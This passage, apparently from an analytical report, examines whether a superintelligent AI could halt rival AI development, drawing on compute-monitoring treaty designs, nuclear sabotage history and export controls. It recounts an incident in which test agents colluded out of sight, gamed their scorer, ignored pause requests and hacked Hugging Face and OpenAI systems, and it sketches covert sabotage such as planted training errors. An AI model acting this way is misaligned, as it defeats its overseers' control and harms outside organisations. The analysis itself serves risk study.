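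To enforce a cap or a ban, the AI would also have to deal with the chips that already exist. The concentration of ownership would help, because five companies' management software controls most of the world's AI chips. An AI that broke into all five companies' software might be able to shut down 71% of the world's capacity without destroying anything, at least until staff regained control. But based on figures for the end of 2025, the other 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the five largest AI developers were using combined.

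## Designs for monitoring computing power worldwide

Researchers have designed worldwide bans on AI development for governments. Nobody has published a plan for an AI to impose such a ban on its rivals, but it would face many of the same problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed designs, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would sign first and bring in as many other states as they could, and the ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they accept that the political will does not exist. No government has tried anything like it, so the draft is evidence of what a ban would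 require, but not of whether anyone could carry it out.

### The rules in MIRI's draft

The agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are allowed without it. The limit for further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek's V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the ban. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A developer seeking approval for a run must hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an official list.

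The rules for chips apply to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and register every chip. They must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. The limit of 16 comes from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

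Under the agreement, inspectors would work inside the declared facilities, using cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre is highly feasible within two years.

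Suspected secret sites are subject to challenge inspections. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country has to accept more than 20 a year. The two powers would also keep spying on each other, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The agreement would also restrict research. Officials would ban or supervise work on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to follow, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

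States that do not join cannot buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips abroad. If credible evidence shows that any state is trying to build superintelligence, members may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, normally after trying sanctions. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked afterwards. The ban would therefore be enforced even against states that never agreed to it.

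### Finding the clusters

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the ban soonest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

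The authorities would have to register each cluster, except for the very largest, shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. The schedule gives them two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult.

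An older design, proposed by Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, does not require gathering the chips in one place. Software built into each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run had produced the snapshot. Inspectors would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices and would let developers keep their models and data private.

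Spot checks allow inspectors to monitor a scheme like this by examining only a sample of chips. If a developer has secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 95%, of picking at least one of them. But spot checks cannot catch chips that the developer never declared. Existing chips also lack secure hardware for this purpose, which Scher and colleagues expect to take another two to five years to develop, so their agreement relies instead on inspectors and on physically concentrating chips.

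Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's. They found that most of the effort goes into policing chips that inspectors already know about. This is the easier part, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Tracking new chips is also feasible, because few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner.

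### Why small clusters are hard to see

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. Hiding a much larger site would take unusual measures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could in principle run under the sea, but that maintaining it there would be extremely hard and might reveal it.

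Electricity records could reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use that much power evenly through the day and night, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out. If it shared a meter with a larger business, the records could only narrow down the list of buildings that inspectors would have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency makes. MIRI's agreement gives foreign inspectors 20 visits, so they would have to trust the host government to do nearly all the searching, even though that government might be hiding the chips.

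One real search for hidden electricity use was largely successful but incomplete. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The province's electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites existed at the peak, each drawing about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. If a fifth of them survived, they could have powered about 13,000 H100s. The company also owned the network and could call the police, advantages that a hostile AI would lack.

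The search is harder because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and MIRI's agreement allows the second use. Inspectors could restrict chips to that use by limiting the connections between them, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Military and intelligence data centres are harder to monitor because the agreement allows less intrusive inspections there to protect secrets, and a state that wanted to cheat might well choose such a site. Gaming computers can also do some of the same work, but neither Shavit nor Koopmanschap and Barten try to control them.

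As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a cluster would need only 1/27 as many chips to produce an equally capable model, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned more than a few good gaming computers. The agreement limits research mainly for this reason. A single discovery could also sharply reduce the compute needed, with little warning. The transformer design alone cut it by a factor of about seven.

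### Training spread over many sites

Chips in a normal training run exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. This requires far less communication but wastes some of the work, because the copies diverge. Splitting a run among eight sites reduces the model's quality about as much as cutting the run's compute by a third, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

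*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across multiple sites. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres. Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models this way, but the sites are large and easy to find. In decentralised training, many small owners pool their chips over the internet and nobody controls the whole network, so a regulator has no single operator to shut down.

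Decentralised training runs are still small. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, names Covenant-72B as the largest published run to use the main family of low-communication methods. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4 and half the amount at which MIRI's agreement would ban a run.

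Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to collect enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

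A state or a rich company would not have to rely on volunteers. Rahman, who works at MIRI, found the agreement's 16-chip limit too loose to prevent distributed training and proposed tighter registration rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving.

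### One ten-thousandth of the world's chips

How complete would a search have to be? Suppose that inspectors find all but one ten-thousandth of 15 million H100-equivalents, a little less than the world had at the end of 2025. They miss 1,500 chips. In practice, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second during training, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. In one year, the hidden chips could therefore do

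1,500 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a search that found 99.99% of the world's chips would leave enough for roughly one GPT-4-sized run a year. The remaining chips could do more with less precise arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second this way, which gives a total of 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. Some of this computing power would be wasted if the chips were spread over many sites.

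At Parshall's rate of power use, the 1,500 chips would draw about 2.4 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect. They would pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days. To keep hidden chips from reaching that limit within a year, inspectors would have to miss no more than about 79 chips, or one in 190,000. Nobody has records nearly that precise. Scher and colleagues, for example, estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China.

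The hidden share is still small compared with the largest training runs. Grok 4 took about 26 times as much compute, and if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest of late 2026 took about 260 times as much. But better algorithms would let the same hidden chips achieve more each year. The table shows how much compute it would take with today's methods to match one year's work by the hidden chips, using the two earlier estimates of how fast the compute required halves.

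| Start of the hidden run | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| In 1 year | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| In 2 years | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| In 3 years | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The hidden chips would match Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over three years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. A leader that used the same algorithms on far more chips would stay well ahead. If an AI's only goal is to keep its lead, 1,500 missing chips may not matter much, but they would eventually make a fixed cap ineffective.

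A gap in compute can also make the hidden project look weaker than it is. Training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about half the compute that the hidden chips could supply in a year, and the American government estimated that the model was only eight months behind the frontier. But DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments, and it may have had help from distillation, which a suppressor could cut off.

A ban would also give the hidden project more time. A training run is too long if one started later, with better chips, better methods and more money, would overtake it. Rahman calculates that the limit today is about four and a half months. If a ban slowed progress as much as MIRI's agreement probably would, runs of up to two years would be worthwhile.

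### What a superintelligence would add

A superintelligence could analyse far more information than any inspectorate. It could compare chip sales, customs declarations, electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements worldwide and notice inconsistencies. Much of the agreement's two-year schedule is for investigations of this kind, which an AI with the same records might finish in days. It could also watch every camera in every declared facility continuously.

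Better analysis would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them. According to Parshall, about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more electricity on average than a 16-chip cluster. Suppose that 100 of them contain hidden chips. If the AI's analysis finds all 100 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, its list will have about 1,040 buildings, and more than nine in ten will contain no hidden chips. Bombing them all would mostly destroy ordinary businesses, and to avoid that the AI would need a person or a machine to look inside.

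The AI would also depend on sensors that other people own. About 85% of commercial electricity meters in the United States are smart meters, which record use every hour or more often, and a skilled hacker might be able to read them. Hacking would not help where the meters are old, where a site generates its own power, or where nobody recorded a sale. A state that knew about the AI could disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and falsify the records on the rest. MIRI's agreement forbids its members to hide things from one another's satellites and other remote sensors, but nobody would have that obligation to a hostile AI.

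Most of the agreement's other tools are legal powers. Governments can order companies to declare their chips, demand sales records, search buildings, close factories and protect informers. An AI without a government's help could steal some of the records and bribe some of the informers, but it could only get its inspectors into a chip factory by making threats. Shavit's scheme would also fail without cooperation, because owners could refuse to install the software. An AI that controlled the American and Chinese governments would have most of these powers where they matter most.

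Timing is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, they argue, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more invasive measures. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have open weights, so nobody can recall them. A superintelligence would start its search even later. By then its closest rivals would probably have models that could do AI research themselves, and it would have to find the chips running those models too.

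## What past sabotage, strikes and export controls achieved

An AI that had found its rivals' chips would still have to stop the rivals from using them. No AI has tried this, but for 80 years states have tried to stop one another's nuclear programmes with supply controls, sabotage and bombs. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

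While only the United States had nuclear weapons, it tried to keep uranium from everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up a trust with the British to secure the best ore then known, most of it in the Belgian Congo. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. But in 1945 Soviet scientists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which they estimated saved them about a year. Soviet mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia later supplied more uranium.

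In June 1946 the United States also offered a deal, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity from mining onwards, inspect all countries and punish offenders, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it never took effect. A leader in AI that proposed a worldwide ban while keeping its own system would meet the same objection.

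Some people wanted to use or threaten force to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman never adopted the idea, and a war would have been hard to win. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. American intelligence also knew very little about the Soviet programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

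### Osirak

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, to make plutonium for a bomb. It knew exactly where the reactor was, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed and destroyed it in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

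In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter says he thinks the attack on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq only slightly, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and most estimates of the reactor's yearly output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). To divert enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could then have cut off the fuel.

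The raid also made Iraq try harder. Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and Jafar came to run the programme. By Reiter's account, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq let international inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while it worked in secret elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing. Some of Reiter's evidence comes from Iraqi scientists' memoirs, and a former weapons inspector has accused one of these scientists, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating.

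Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack had mixed effects. It set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter disagrees about what Iraq was doing before the raid, and dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979. Both agree that Iraq worked harder and more secretly afterwards. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

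American-led bombing in the 1991 Gulf War missed much of this programme because the planners didn't know which sites existed. Iraq's defeat ended the programme by allowing United Nations inspectors to search the country and destroy what they found.

### Sixteen attacks compared

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) draws on all known attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, as well as cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Its analysis of results covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Only two targets were hit in peacetime: Osirak and the reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. These raids delayed the targets' programmes only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important buildings were.

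Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute Israel's success partly to Iraq and Syria each having kept their main facilities in one place. When a programme could recover, attackers had to strike again. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the Vemork plant, Germany's source of heavy water for its reactor experiments, in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. The Allies bombed the plant in November, and the following February saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water.

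Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a state with little nuclear technology may decide after an attack that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that has already mastered every step may build a bomb sooner. This hypothesis is based on very few cases. If it also holds for AI, an attack may speed up the rivals a suppressor most needs to stop, because they already know how to build frontier models.

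### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is a closer model for what an AI might do. It attacked Iran's Natanz plant, where centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at supersonic speed. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing their operators normal readings.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred Stuxnet's damage from the number of centrifuges Iran replaced. Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. That was about 12% of the peak number installed, which the Christian Science Monitor gives as 8,692.

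Iran recovered from the Stuxnet cyberattack on its Natanz nuclear plant within months. Hundreds of replacement machines arrived despite international sanctions, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). Jones's *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) used inspectors' data and found that Iran kept enriching uranium at a steady rate. Albright and colleagues, quoted in Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. That stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

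Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence that Stuxnet did any damage circumstantial and thought the worm might even have benefited Iran. A Belfer Center brief concludes that Stuxnet probably cost its makers more than it cost the defenders. An AI that could write such code in hours would avoid that expense, but the code could still be discovered. Stuxnet spread beyond the Natanz enrichment plant, and after security researchers identified it in 2010, Iran could clean its computers.

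### The strikes on Iran since 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. American aircraft then dropped 14 bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at up to two years. Israel and the United States struck Iran again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

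On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since June 2025 (*Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, Free Press Journal, 2026). By that measure the damage has lasted 16 months, far longer than the leaked estimate. It is unclear how much of the delay the original damage caused, because the second round of strikes and the prospect of a third also gave Iran reason to wait.

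But the IAEA can see much less than before. Iran suspended cooperation with it after the first strikes. According to a confidential IAEA report described in Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), the agency had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. In June Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026), but four months later he was still asking for access.

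The missing information matters because Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons normally use. The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms of such material potentially enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten. Much of it may be under rubble. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving it would take weeks or months and require special machines. Satellites can show that nobody is repairing Fordow, but they cannot rule out a small plant in an undiscovered tunnel.

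### Attacks on data centres

During the same war, in March 2026, Iranian drones hit several of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said that Amazon supported the American military. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the drones damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage.

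Amazon divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres far enough apart that an ordinary accident should disable only one zone. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain at once, more than Amazon had designed its backup systems to withstand. Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres.

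Most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. The attack therefore disabled the buildings for more than six months but stopped most of the work for much less time. Amazon had little reason to hurry back, because these were ordinary cloud sites in a war zone. A government that thought its main AI laboratory vital would probably rebuild faster. But Amazon's customers could move only because other regions had room for them, and an attack on every region at once would leave them nowhere to go.

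### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips, and the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

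The controls did make chips scarce. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the chip bans, rather than money, as his company's main problem.

Smuggling made up for some of the shortage. The estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 is uncertain, but it is far larger than the number authorities have caught. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or about a twentieth of the 2024 estimate. Renting chips abroad has become far more important, and in 2026 it gives Chinese companies about as much computing power as they owned at the end of 2025.

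China has also been replacing American chips with its own, though more slowly. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese technology companies a reason to buy from it. As Huawei's chips improve, the controls hold China back less. Beijing now discourages the use of Nvidia chips in China, even though Washington has agreed to allow exports of some better ones again.

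Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the export controls, so nobody can say how much time they have gained. But China has stayed within about a year of the leader with about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. On this evidence, a partial blockade can delay a capable rival but is unlikely to keep it below a fixed level of ability.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Large AI projects, like nuclear programmes, depend on a few conspicuous sites that take years to build and can be wrecked with ordinary weapons. But an attack on an enrichment plant can bury the enriched uranium along with the machines, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its model weights in several countries. If its data centre burns down, it can load the weights on to any suitable chips it can get. The attack delays the developer until it finds those chips, which may take much less time than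 rebuilding. A suppressor therefore has to deal with the world's spare chips as well as those its rivals are using.

A short delay matters more in AI, however. In the earlier example, the leader has six months to act before a follower reaches the critical level of ability. Sabotage that delayed the follower by another six months would give the leader twelve. Six months is a quarter of the longest delay the Pentagon claimed for the 2025 strikes on Iran. An AI could cause that delay without destroying anything, for example by introducing a training error that engineers took months to notice.

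The victim's response could cancel the gain from an attack. By Reiter's figures, Iraq spent about 25 times as much on its nuclear programme after Osirak, but it needed years to train people and build plants. A government that discovered an attack on its AI laboratories could requisition chips from cloud companies within weeks.

All these attackers were states with limited aims. Israel wanted to keep particular enemies from building one kind of weapon, and it didn't try to govern Iraq or Syria afterwards. A superintelligence might be less restrained, and it could attack again each time a rival resumed work. The nearest precedent for such sustained pressure is Iraq after 1991, where inspections, sanctions and occasional bombing kept the nuclear programme from restarting for 12 years. Iraq was a defeated country with no nuclear weapons and few allies, yet the United States still couldn't be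 sure the programme had ended. It invaded in 2003, partly to find weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

### Cases missing from the record

The record of past cases may understate how effective suppression has been, because it leaves out two kinds of success. The first is undetected sabotage. Israel announced its strike on Osirak, but successful sabotage may look like bad luck and go unrecorded. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so if Stuxnet had not spread beyond Natanz, engineers might still blame poor workmanship for the 1,000 that Iran replaced. The second is deterrence. The list of strikes does not include states that gave up a programme, or never began one, because they feared an attack.

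Other omissions make it look more effective, because governments choose their targets and tend to pass over those they think too difficult. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. But Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation does not generally deter states from attacking. States accept serious consequences if they think the other country might use its weapons.

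Still, the peacetime successes came against Iraq and Syria, which had few nuclear facilities and relied on foreign suppliers. An AI trying to stop all rivals would have to take on the United States and China, or whichever of them it did not already control. Both have nuclear weapons, many data centres and thousands of people who know how to build frontier models. Nobody has tried to stop a programme of that kind by force, so the results of past attacks probably overstate how well the same tools would work against either country.

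## What today's AI systems have done to other organisations' computers

An AI could also attack its rivals' computers. This would be less likely to start a war than bombing the rivals, and it might go unnoticed for months. To disable a laboratory this way, the AI would have to get into the network, reach the training machines and do damage that the staff could not quickly repair. AI systems have already broken into a real company. None of the known cases was an attempt to stop rival AI development, so they are better evidence of ability than of intent.

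### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. The designers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible.

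Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

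The agents seem to have acted mainly to pass their test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the code, and they hoped to find data at Hugging Face that would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

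The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Some gathered information for the rest by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own test. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part, and others that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Copies of an AI can evidently pursue a common aim without instructions from people, but these copies were far from the single, united agent that Bostrom's argument assumes.

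The attack ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR could not establish why. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face recovered quickly. Three days later, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models or software, and had already closed the original weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

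### The delay at OpenAI

OpenAI lost more time than Hugging Face did, because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 4 July, before the main attack, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had rebuilt the server by 8 July, which also erased an earlier message board, but the agents set up a new board the same day. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. After a security alert that day, staff investigated and began stopping the test runs.

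OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security work. On 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. This is the closest an AI is publicly known to have come to disabling a frontier laboratory. However, OpenAI itself chose to pause the training while it improved its security, and a company that feared losing a race might have carried on.

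OpenAI kept its position despite the pause, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. But OpenAI was already preparing Astra in August, so any lasting delay may affect only later models.

The agents had started inside OpenAI's network, in a test environment without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its products. An outside attacker would first have to get inside. On the other hand, Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and most of their concealment was aimed at the scorer. Even so, about ten weeks passed between the first message, on 12 May, and the alert on 19 July. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how far it went.

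### How good AI systems are at hacking

*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* concludes that the hacking skills already known from Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were enough to carry out the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic had announced an earlier model of the Mythos family, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Only selected organisations were given access, and they used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

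A hacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

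It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when used on curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked many times.

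Models have improved since then. Britain's AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them without help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, never did.

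According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, if an attempt costs $50, an attacker can afford to make thousands of them.

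GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, which came only a few months later, succeeded every time. An AI may therefore need only a small lead on a general index to defeat a particular defence.

### What attackers have done with AI

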